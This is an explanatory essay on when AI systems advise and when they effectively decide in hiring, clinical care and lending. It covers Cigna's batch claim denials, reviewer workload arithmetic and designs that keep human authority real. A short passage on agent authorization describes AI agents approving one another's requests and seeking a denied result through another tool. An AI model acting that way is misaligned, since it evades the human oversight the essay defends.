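# AI That Informs and AI That Decides: System Design for Hiring, Medicine and Lending

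## The difference between advising and deciding

Employers, hospitals and banks use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about individual people, such as which applicants to interview, which patient to see first and whether to grant a loan. The system may give a score, a ranking or a suggested diagnosis to a person, who then decides. It may also make the decision itself, so that an applicant can be rejected without anyone at the company having considered the application. The difference is hard to see from outside, and organisations sometimes let software decide while believing that they are only taking advice from it.

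An *advisory system* is an AI system whose output a person uses to make a decision. A *deciding system* is one whose output settles the outcome for the person affected unless someone steps in. So software that sends out rejection letters overnight is a deciding system, even if a manager could log on and stop them.

*Decision authority* is the recognised power to settle a case, with the information, time and standing to use it. *Effective influence* is how much an output changes outcomes, whoever formally decides. A doctor may sign every prescription on a ward, yet nearly always prescribe the drug that the software proposed. That alone does not prove the software has much influence, since the doctor might have chosen the same drugs without it. Its influence is limited to the prescriptions that would have been different if it had made no proposal or a different one.

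### Four stages of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a decision into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, a bank can have software pull an applicant's credit file and estimate the chance of default, leave the choice to a loan officer, and have software pay out the money once the officer approves the loan. If the bank then lets the software approve everyone whose estimated risk falls below a set figure, it has changed only the choosing stage, but the system now decides rather than advises.

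Parasuraman and colleagues rated the degree of automation on a ten-step scale that goes back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest step, the computer gives no help. Further up, it narrows the options to a few, then suggests one, then carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next step, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At the top, it acts and ignores the human. A system moves from advising to deciding at the veto step, because from there on it acts even if the human does nothing.

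A person who makes the final choice may still have little to do. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (2025) that designers often automate human reasoning when they mean to support it. If the system delivers a finished conclusion, the person has to interpret the system's analysis instead of analysing the case. The argument is conceptual and the paper reports no experiment of its own, but it points to a weakness in looking only at who makes the final choice.

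### A thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and a system ranks them by predicted fit. A recruiter reads the top 50 applications, interviews 10 people and hires from among them. The ranking eliminated the other 950 applicants without anyone reading their applications, although the arrangement looks advisory because the software gathers and analyzes information and the recruiter makes every hire.

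For the top 50 applicants, the system is advisory, because the recruiter can see that the third-ranked application is thin and the 41st is excellent, and can act on it. For everyone else, the system decides, because they are rejected solely on their rank. The terms therefore describe what a system does in a given case, and a single product can do both.

The recruiter can catch errors only in the applications they read. If the system places a weak applicant too high, the recruiter will probably notice. If it misreads a strong application and places it 400th, no later step can catch the mistake, and the employer is unlikely to learn of it because it only sees how the people it hired turn out. A recruiter who comes to trust the ranking has seen only one twentieth of it.

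The employer uses the software to save time. At two minutes each, 1,000 applications take more than 33 hours to read, and 50 take an hour and forty minutes. Removing the software would not guarantee that every application gets read, since a recruiter with two hours to spare might read only the first 50 to arrive. The software changes why some people's applications go unread, and it may apply the same criteria at every employer that buys it.

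The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* (2026). Most of them regarded their tools as decision support because hiring managers reviewed scores and selected candidates by hand. But the report's section *Meaningful human involvement* describes frequent signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings are better evidence that this problem exists than of how common it is.

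In one ICO case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice starts with the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. Although the manager clicks the button for each rejection, the ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated decisions.

Two job applicants in the United States make a similar allegation in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a class action complaint filed in January 2026 against a company that sells hiring software. They allege that Eightfold's product ranks applicants from 0 to 5 by "likelihood of success", and that employers often discard lower-ranked applicants before anyone looks at their applications. Eightfold disputes the claims (Fortune, 2026).

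### Other places where a decision can hide

A cut-off score does openly what the recruiter's 50th place does by accident. If everyone below 60 out of 100 is rejected, the person who chose 60 has decided more cases than anyone who later opens a file. A filter works earlier and is harder to notice. When software removes applicants without a degree before ranking the rest, the recruiter sees what looks like a complete list and has no reason to ask who is missing. A default determines the outcome when nobody attends to a case. If a loan form arrives with "decline" already ticked and the officer must justify any change in writing, a busy officer will decline more people than they would with a blank form.

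Ordering a queue can also amount to a decision when time matters. The ICO's *What is ADM?*, draft guidance of March 2026 on automated decision-making, gives the example of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients into urgency categories by their symptoms, medical history and demographic indicators. The hospital turns no one away, but a patient whom the system wrongly places at the back has to wait longer, and for some conditions the delay causes harm.

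*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), a paper on computer system design, has a general term for this relation. One decision point *dominates* another if its outcome determines the later one's options, information or criterion for judgment. In hiring, a filter limits the recruiter's options, a ranking determines which applications the recruiter learns about, and someone's earlier definition of "fit" supplies the criterion. According to Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, authority begins at such points, where merit becomes a score and opportunity becomes an eligibility threshold.

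An employer might reply that people made the decision because they chose the filter, the cut-off and the definition of fit. The ICO rejects this argument for fit scores because the design work happens long before anyone applies, so it cannot alter a specific outcome. That reasoning seems right when software applies preset weights to a career history that nobody foresaw. It is less convincing for a rule such as "must hold a nursing licence", because the rule's author knew exactly how it would affect each applicant and left nothing for the software to judge.

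### Why formal authority and effective influence come apart

Economists studied this problem in human organisations well before AI raised it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a superior can always overrule a subordinate. Each of them puts effort into learning which project is best. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project she prefers, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth on average a fraction *α* of *B* to her, and she approves it, because an uninformed choice of her own could turn out much worse. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

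*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B*.

The second term covers the cases in which she has the right to decide but he controls the decision, which occur with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*. If she finds out enough in 10% of cases and he does in 90%, he controls 81% of the decisions, although she could reverse any of them.

*E* falls when the superior has too many matters to look into or too little time for each, like a recruiter with 1,000 applications or a doctor at the end of a full clinic. Aghion and Tirole also find that, in a sense, the best-run organisations are always somewhat overloaded, because a superior who checked everything would gain little from having subordinates. The same holds for software. An employer buys a ranking tool to read less, and reading less both saves time and reduces the employer's control.

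The model needs adjusting before it fits an AI system. Software has no career to advance, so *α* has to stand for how closely the target the system optimises matches what the employer or the patient needs. In the model, a subordinate who has learned nothing prefers to admit it and recommend no project, but a ranking system ranks all 1,000 applicants even if its data are uninformative about some of them, unless its designers have given it a way to hand those cases back.

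A person's approval counts only if they can inspect the relevant evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. These conditions come from *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026), which is about research teams, but they also apply to a hospital or a bank. Without these means, a person has formal authority but not decision authority, and may still be blamed for outcomes they never controlled.

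Even a person who has all of these means may not use them well. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) adds that people may follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model approves because they know too little to do better, whereas a loan officer with automation bias has the contrary evidence and gives it too little weight. More time per case should help an overloaded officer, and a biased one may need the information in a different form or order, but neither remedy would help the 950 applicants whose files nobody opened.

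### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes when a wrong answer does serious harm, when nobody can easily undo it, and when the person affected has little choice about submitting to it. To assess harm, the ICO considers the effect on someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices, and notes that a decision that matters little to most people can seriously affect someone already at risk. The amount of a welfare payment may determine whether a person can rent a home. A shop can put through a wrongly declined card payment an hour later, but a hospital cannot recover the months lost to a missed tumour. A shopper can ignore a recommendation, whereas a job applicant can seldom refuse the employer's screening and remain a candidate. Ji observes that disadvantaged people are the least able to absorb the harm when a system steers them wrongly.

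In hiring, the typical decision is whether to invite an applicant to the next round or reject them. In clinical care, it is which condition to diagnose and which treatment to give. In lending, it is whether to grant credit, how much, and at what price.

In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose dividing authority between humans and AI by level of risk. AI would have full autonomy over routine work such as data entry, need human supervision when it makes proposals of moderate risk, and play only a supporting role in high-risk tasks, where humans would make the final decision. They add that human choices must truly shape the outcome, and most of the difficulty lies in meeting that condition. The employer with 1,000 applicants could in good faith call its ranking a supporting tool, even though human choices did not truly shape the outcome for 950 of them.

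There are four competing views on how to design AI for these decisions. The most familiar is that the system should make a recommendation and a person should approve or reject it at the end, which practitioners call sign-off. Critics who think this comes too late want designers to build human authority into the whole system, so that no output can trigger the consequential act by itself. Others want the system to lay out the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. Still others think the system should decide by itself wherever it meets conditions that people have set in advance, such as a demonstrated error rate and a working route of appeal.

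## The case for a recommendation followed by human sign-off

Sign-off is the most common of the four designs. For example, a loan officer confirms a refusal, or an insurer's doctor signs a denial that software prepared. An *override* is a human decision that differs from the system's recommendation. The design's main defenders are the companies that build and buy such systems. In 2026 several business groups explained their reasoning in letters to Colorado's attorney general, who was writing rules for a state law on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

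### Why organisations choose it

Sign-off keeps a named person responsible. A doctor who signs a treatment plan answers for it to the patient, the hospital and a licensing board, whether the idea came from a colleague, a textbook or a program. Legislators wrote most professional duties with people in mind, and an organisation can keep relying on those duties if a person still signs off. CCIA's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), a letter from an association of communications and technology firms, describes medical billing and note-taking software as assisting practitioners "who retain ultimate professional responsibility".

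The design also brings the system's accuracy to every case, even when the reviewer is tired or inexperienced. The software applies the same standard to the last file of the day as to the first. The reviewer can add information the system lacked, such as what a former employer said in a phone call. The design is easy to introduce because the organisation keeps its staff, forms and chain of command and adds one step at the end.

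Business groups also want the law to reward companies for keeping a reviewer. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects to a draft Colorado rule under which regulators would presume that an AI output influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and reached the same result. A trained reviewer who studied the file and independently agreed with the tool would trigger the presumption. Crenshaw argues that this "penalizes accuracy" and gives companies less reason to pay for human review. Crenshaw is right that a match does not prove influence, since two competent readers of one file will often agree. But the draft lets a company rebut the presumption by showing that its reviewer independently examined substantial information, and a company whose reviewers do that should have the records to show it.

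AI laboratories also require human review in their terms of use. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment, credit, insurance and medicine. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review advice and decisions in consumer-facing uses such as healthcare, finance and employment. These terms make the customer responsible for the review, and a laboratory cannot easily see how carefully the customer's staff carry it out. CCIA asked Colorado to let a general prohibition in a chatbot's terms of service satisfy one part of the law, without requiring the developer to monitor what customers do.

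### What a real sign-off needs

The whole argument assumes that the reviewer has decision authority and could have refused. In practice that takes:

- time to read the file and think about it;
- the evidence underneath the recommendation, since a score alone gives the reviewer nothing to check;
- the competence to judge that evidence;
- the power to refuse, including a working way to stop or change the outcome;
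- no penalty for refusing, whether in pay, in targets or in a manager's opinion.

Business groups accept much of this list. SIFMA, an association of brokers, investment banks and asset managers, argues in its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) that a review should be judged by the reviewer's competence and authority, and that the reviewer need not sit in a separate part of the organisation. CCIA suggests asking whether the decision-maker can disregard the output "without professional consequence". It also gives a tool that ranks job applicants for an employer who interviews only those at the top as a clear example of software that influences decisions. So at least one industry association would not say that the recruiter with 1,000 applicants has full human authority over the process.

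The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the European Union's own institutions, has examined how human reviewers work in practice. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of Poland's public employment service, which between 2014 and 2019 used software to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers were allowed to override the category, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do it. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for checking each notice, but management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper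 check.

Even without a hostile manager, a reviewer may find it safer to agree with the algorithm. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) explains that when others regard the algorithm as responsible for a decision, departing from it can seem risky to the person involved. This complicates the argument from responsibility, because putting a reviewer's name on the decision may make them more reluctant to disagree as well as more careful.

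### The arithmetic of a queue

A reviewer who has to clear 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each file, or 63 with an hour of breaks. In that time, the reviewer has to open the file, read the recommendation, compare it with the evidence and record a decision.

A sensible reviewer would spend longer on the hard cases, which leaves less time for the others. Spending ten minutes on each of 30 difficult files takes five hours and leaves 29 seconds for each of the remaining 370. The reviewer also has to identify the difficult files, and with so little time will probably rely on the system's own score to do so. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a five-minute written explanation, every refusal uses the time allotted to four other files.

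If a proper reading takes six minutes, one person can read 80 files a day, so a queue of 400 files a day needs five reviewers. An organisation that employs only one limits each reading to just over a minute.

In its letter, SIFMA asks Colorado to let companies refuse human review of high-volume decisions, such as rejected job applications and credit card denials, when reassessing them would be commercially unreasonable and the company has disclosed the criteria that led to the denial. People would request these reviews after an adverse outcome, so there would be fewer reviews than denials. If even those are too expensive, careful sign-off on every denial would cost more, and sign-off is cheap only when the reviewer spends very little time on it.

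### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known example is PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", a process used by Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported on it in March 2023 with The Capitol Forum. Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it considered each one necessary. When the codes on a claim did not match the list, software flagged the claim for denial. Former employees said company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

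Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Even if she had worked on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld it on appeal, partly because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the file and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

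Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to review them. PxDx made signing off on a denial almost free, and this changed which claims Cigna refused as well as how fast it refused them. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, its staff estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year of a kind it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million.

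Cigna disputes this account and told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. In a press release, Cigna (2023) presented PxDx as a way to speed up payments to doctors for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. On its website, Cigna adds that PxDx covers about 50 tests and procedures, applies only after treatment, and results in automatic payment of 94% of the claims it checks. The company says that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and that most patients treated within its network should owe nothing extra. It also says that its medical directors review the mismatched claims and have no incentive to deny them.

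Much of Cigna's account is compatible with ProPublica's figures. If 6% of checked claims fail, 300,000 denials would imply about 5 million checks, most of which ended in prompt payment. But nobody needed a doctor's judgement to pay those claims. The dispute is about the denied claims, and Cigna's page does not state how long its doctors spend on them.

Cigna also says that PxDx is simple sorting technology and involves no algorithms or AI. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm, while admitting that it has used the process to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. If doctors approved the output unread, PxDx was a deciding system for the claims it flagged, whatever it is called and however simple its matching rule.

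The lawsuit, which patients filed in 2023, raises a similar issue. The plaintiffs say Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the tool. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejects the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge considered only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, and made no finding about what the doctors did. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits and found that three plaintiffs lacked standing, but did not dismiss a claim that Cigna had breached its duties as a plan administrator. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025), an insurance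 broker's summary, reports that a claim under California's unfair competition law also survived.

The case has not reached trial. In August 2026 Cigna and two of the plaintiffs filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

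Time pressure at Cigna extended beyond batch denials. A later ProPublica article, reposted by the doctors' group PNHP, describes internal dashboards from early 2022 that allowed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance, or 120 requests in an eight-hour day. A Cigna reviewer named Day recalled messages from medical directors who said they could not do the job well in four minutes, even though that is 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds.

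### The objection that a reviewer protects the system

Critics of sign-off think a nominal reviewer can be worse than none. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are generally unable to do the checking they require. He says the requirement then makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt it without fixing it, and both agency and vendor can avoid answering for the harm. Van Terheyden's letter, for example, carried a doctor's signature, which suggested a clinical judgement about his case, but the same doctor had denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month.

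The EDPS similarly argues that organisations may test their software less thoroughly if they expect a reviewer to catch mistakes, and that relying on people as the last safeguard risks legitimising defective systems. When something goes wrong, blame tends to fall on the person closest to the controls. The EDPS cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology at their own expense, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

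The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described another difficulty in a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes. She observed that engineers install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working properly. This complicates the argument from accuracy, because a better system strengthens the case for sending its recommendation to every reviewer but also makes the remaining errors harder for a reviewer to find.

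### Staffing and measuring review

Defenders can reply that these failures come from bad review, and that an organisation can staff review properly, measure it and improve it. But proper staffing is expensive. At four minutes each, 300,000 denials would take 20,000 hours to review, or about 63 doctors working full time for two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors and would add to the cost of medicine. This expense weakens any defence of sign-off that assumes careful review will be inexpensive.

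Measurement is easier. Suppose the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors but wrongly overturns a share *w* of the correct recommendations. The error rate of the final decisions is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

A system with a 5% error rate gets 20 of 400 files wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of those errors fixes eight. If the same reviewer also overturns 1% of the 380 correct recommendations, they add about four errors, leaving 16 instead of 20. If they overturn 3%, they add about 11, leaving 23, which is more than the system made alone. An organisation that knows only how often its reviewers agree with the system cannot tell whether they are reducing errors or adding them. An outside audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation 95% of the time,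 which could reflect an accurate tool or inattentive officers.

Planted cases can help separate the two. Airport security software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. A bank or insurer could plant files with known errors in the same way. The EDPS also recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's failures during training, which research has found reduces automation bias. For important cases, it recommends having a second person judge without seeing the first person's answer. Where there are too many cases to review in full, staff can check a sample, but they will then find many errors only after the decision has taken effect.

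Reviewing individual cases well cannot fix a system whose method is unsound. For example, some software supposedly recognises emotions in job interviews, and the EDPS thinks employers should reject it outright. A diligent recruiter could overrule such a tool for one candidate after another, and the employer would still be using it on the next. Green and the EDPS therefore want institutions to review a system before anyone deploys it. A defender of sign-off can accept that condition, but sign-off is then no longer the main safeguard.

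## The case for building human authority into the system

Some designers accept most of the criticism of sign-off. They conclude that if human reviewers tend to approve whatever reaches them, approval alone should not be enough to complete the process. Reviewers should have to make a judgement that requires them to consider the case.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, treat human authority as a property of a system's design. They consider a "human in the loop" too weak a safeguard, because a person can be present in a process without controlling it, and they list four properties that a system should have. Authorised staff should be able to reject an output without disrupting the work. Staff should also be able to see which model, version, data and rules produced it. Ambiguous or serious cases should go automatically to a higher level of review, and no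 output should directly trigger the consequential act. The paper is conceptual and gives no evidence that these properties improve decisions. It concerns armed forces that depend on commercial AI suppliers, but a bank or a hospital could adopt all four properties.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) applies a similar standard to the reviewer. It counts people as overseers only if they are prepared and in a position to monitor a system and intervene in a way that substantially reduces its risks. Someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without judging any of them does not qualify.

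Designers have at least six ways to build in a judgement, and they can combine them.

### Judgement-first design

In a *judgement-first design*, the person records a judgement before seeing the system's output. A loan officer opens an application and sees the form, the bank statements and the credit file, but no score. The officer enters "approve" or "decline" with a short reason, and the software locks the entry before showing the score. The officer can then keep the first decision or record a different one, and gives a reason either way.

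The design is meant to prevent anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on people who see it before they have formed their own view. Researchers measure this pull by comparing a person's first and final answers, as in the three-stage procedure of *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), where participants predict, receive advice and predict again. For numerical estimates, a common measure is

*weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)*.

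If an officer first puts the risk of default at 10%, the system's estimate is 20% and the officer settles on 15%, the officer has given that estimate a weight of 0.5. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave an AI's estimates an average weight of 0.51, and anchored more strongly under time pressure. Moving halfway can be reasonable, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. But an officer who sees the system's figure first may never form an independent estimate to average it with.

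In one early test, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings together with the image, while others had to enter provisional findings before seeing the AI's. Both groups took about as long, despite the extra step. However, the radiologists who answered first agreed less with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so the design can also make people less likely to accept good advice.

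### No self-execution

*No self-execution* is a rule that no system output can by itself trigger a consequential act, such as refusing a loan. A bank could let its scoring software record a score but not an outcome. The database that releases refusal letters and payments would accept an entry only from a named person's credential, with a reason attached, so no applicant would be refused unless a person acted.

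*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a general version of this design for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The model can only propose an action. Ordinary code outside the model then authorises the proposal, denies it or halts the run until a person approves. The code logs every proposal and decision. After a denial, the agent may not seek the same result through another tool.

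Accountants have long used a similar rule, separation of duties, under which the person who prepares a payment cannot also approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a warning that this protection can fail with AI agents, because they can approve one another's requests. If a bank has one agent draft a loan refusal and another approve it, the refusal may pass through both steps without any human judgement.

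The rule also depends on how the software enforces it. *ContextNest* (2026), which describes a system for controlling the documents that AI agents may use, enforces the separation of author and approver at the point where programs change records. If the rule existed only on the user's screen, another program could bypass it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that an approval may cover an earlier version of an action than the one the system carries out, so the software should tie each approval to an exact version. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend checking authority for every action rather than granting broad permission at the start, so an officer's morning login would not count as authorisation for the refusals issued that day.

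Barring the software from carrying out its own decisions would not have stopped Cigna's batch denials, because doctors did sign them. To prevent them, the software would also have to accept only one case at a time and require a reason specific to that case. It should ask for a reason whether the person agrees with the AI or overrides it. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulated interface for psychologists, confirming the AI's recommendation takes one click, while overriding it requires a short attestation, which the designers included to discourage impulsive changes. This makes it easier for a tired psychologist to agree than to override.

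Typing reasons takes time, and staff under pressure may paste in the same sentence for every case. Requiring a person to authorize each decision also removes the fallback of a default decision, so the queue stops when staff are ill. A patient who needs urgent treatment cannot wait for a missing credential, so a hospital needs an emergency procedure that staff can use at once and explain later.

### Division of work

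A designer can also limit the system to gathering and organising information. For a loan, the software may fetch bank statements, sort the transactions, put events in order and flag missing documents. It has no field for a score or recommendation, so the loan officer has no conclusion to approve. The officer still saves time, mostly on clerical work.

Zheng and colleagues observe that someone who controls which evidence or alternatives others see can shape a choice even without having final approval. Software that selects three pages of a 60-page file for a summary can influence the decision in the same way.

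Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa applications into simplified views. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports complaints from lawyers and advocates that officers sometimes relied on the condensed information instead of reading the full application, and that refusals used generic reasons unconnected to the applicant's evidence. IRCC replies that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. That may be correct, but it doesn't address the complaint that officers sometimes don't read the full application.

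A summary is safer if every line links to its source page and the software lists the documents it left out. The software could also require officers to open the full file before refusing an application. Each safeguard takes up some of the time the summary saved.

### One-sided authority

Under one-sided authority, the system may approve a case or move it forward but never reject it. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes such a tool for applications to extend a visit to Canada. The tool approves the eligibility of the most routine applicants and sends everyone else to an officer for a full review, but it cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. An officer still carries out the security and criminal checks for the routine cases, makes the final decision and can overturn the finding of eligibility. For some other types of application, IRCC automates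 the whole approval, which makes the software a deciding system for the people it approves.

The pattern prevents software from rejecting someone whose file nobody has read. The institution usually suffers from a mistaken approval, although a borrower who cannot repay the loan suffers too.

Applicants whom the tool does not approve may still be worse off. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants deserve approval, and the tool correctly approves 700 of them. Of the 300 left for officers, 200 deserve approval. Officers who used to see nine good applications in ten now see two in three, and they may become more suspicious of every application. This can happen even if they never see a score, because they know that the tool did not approve any file that reaches them.

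IRCC has tried to limit this effect. According to Das and colleagues, its impact assessment for visitor visas says that officers will not learn the sorting rules or receive the system's analysis. For work permits, IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describes a spreadsheet that presents the sorting result neutrally, and training that tells officers not to let it influence them. Staff also monitor whether officers reach the same positive findings as the tools. That check can reveal mistaken approvals, but it would not reveal that officers had become harsher with other applicants.

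In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed says she thinks officers look for reasons to refuse a file once it has been flagged as high-risk. She also cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. Her claim about refusals is an interpretation, not a measured effect, and the article reports that no comparable independent review has examined whether the sorting system produces uneven outcomes.

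Letting software approve applicants but not reject them makes little sense when places are limited. A bank can approve one borrower without refusing another, but if software fills an employer's ten interview slots, it has rejected the remaining applicants.

### The system as a second check

The system can also wait until a person has drafted a decision, and raise an alert only if it finds a problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that works this way at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. When a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, a language model reviews the record up to that point. A green tick means it found no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert appears as a pop-up that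 the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician still makes every final decision.

An earlier version ran only when the clinician pressed a button, which clinicians did in about 60% of visits. The new version checks every visit, even when the clinician feels sure, so it catches mistakes the clinician would not think to ask about. The clinician also forms a view before seeing any advice.

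Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Setting thresholds was also difficult. Early versions raised too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories, so Penda relaxed that standard but kept the alert for missing vital signs. Clinicians may stop reading alerts if they see too many, or treat a green tick as proof that they are right if they see few.

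Clinicians can also reject good advice, so a design can preserve human authority without ensuring that people use it well. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues asked experts to review 1,000 red alerts in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial of AI Consult published in 2026. The experts rated 92% of the alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the trial found no significant reduction in treatment failure.

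### A second person for disagreements and unusual cases

When a person and the system disagree, the software can send the case to a second person instead of leaving the first to settle it. It can do the same with cases unlike those the system was built on, such as a loan application from someone with no credit history. The software blocks the outcome until the second person responds.

The referral should be automatic, because the people who most need a second opinion may be the least likely to ask for one. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when the AI disagreed.

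Suppose an officer gets 10% of loan decisions wrong, the system gets 8% wrong, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in

*0.10 × 0.92 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 16.4%*

of cases. A second officer then sees 92% of the first officer's errors. But suppose both rely on the same faulty credit files and are wrong together in 5% of cases. Disagreements fall to 8%, and the second officer sees only half of the first one's errors. The bank would have fewer disputes and might take this as a good sign. Sending a random sample of agreements to the second officer as well would help reveal the shared mistakes.

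The second person should read the file before seeing either answer, and needs a way to mark a case as debatable. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, used a suitable procedure. When a reviewer's verdict differed from a reference panel's, the reviewer saw the panel's reasoning, then chose to revise the verdict, keep it or call the case ambiguous, and gave a one-line reason. Reviewers were told that keeping the original verdict was acceptable. The study returned cases to the same reviewer, but a bank could offer the same three options to two officers comparing their answers.

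Disagreement between a person and an AI is an imperfect guide to where human judgment is useful. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) examines a rule that sends people the points on which they are most likely to disagree with the AI, regardless of whether settling the disagreement would improve the prediction. A loan officer and a system might differ widely on how well an applicant's business plan is written, even if the writing has nothing to do with repayment. In the paper's experiments, rules that also accounted for how much each point mattered to the outcome consistently did better.

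### Measuring whether the authority is real

An organisation can install all six patterns and still have reviewers who follow the system in every case. It needs measurements to find out.

The *override rate*, the share of recommendations that people reject, is the easiest to collect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for automation in software security, compares it with the machine's measured error rate. A reviewer who never overrides a system that is known to make mistakes is not reviewing. But a higher rate does not prove that the reviewer is doing well, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns. With the symbols used earlier for sign-off, where the system's error rate is *e* and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of correct recommendations, the override rate is

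*ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*.

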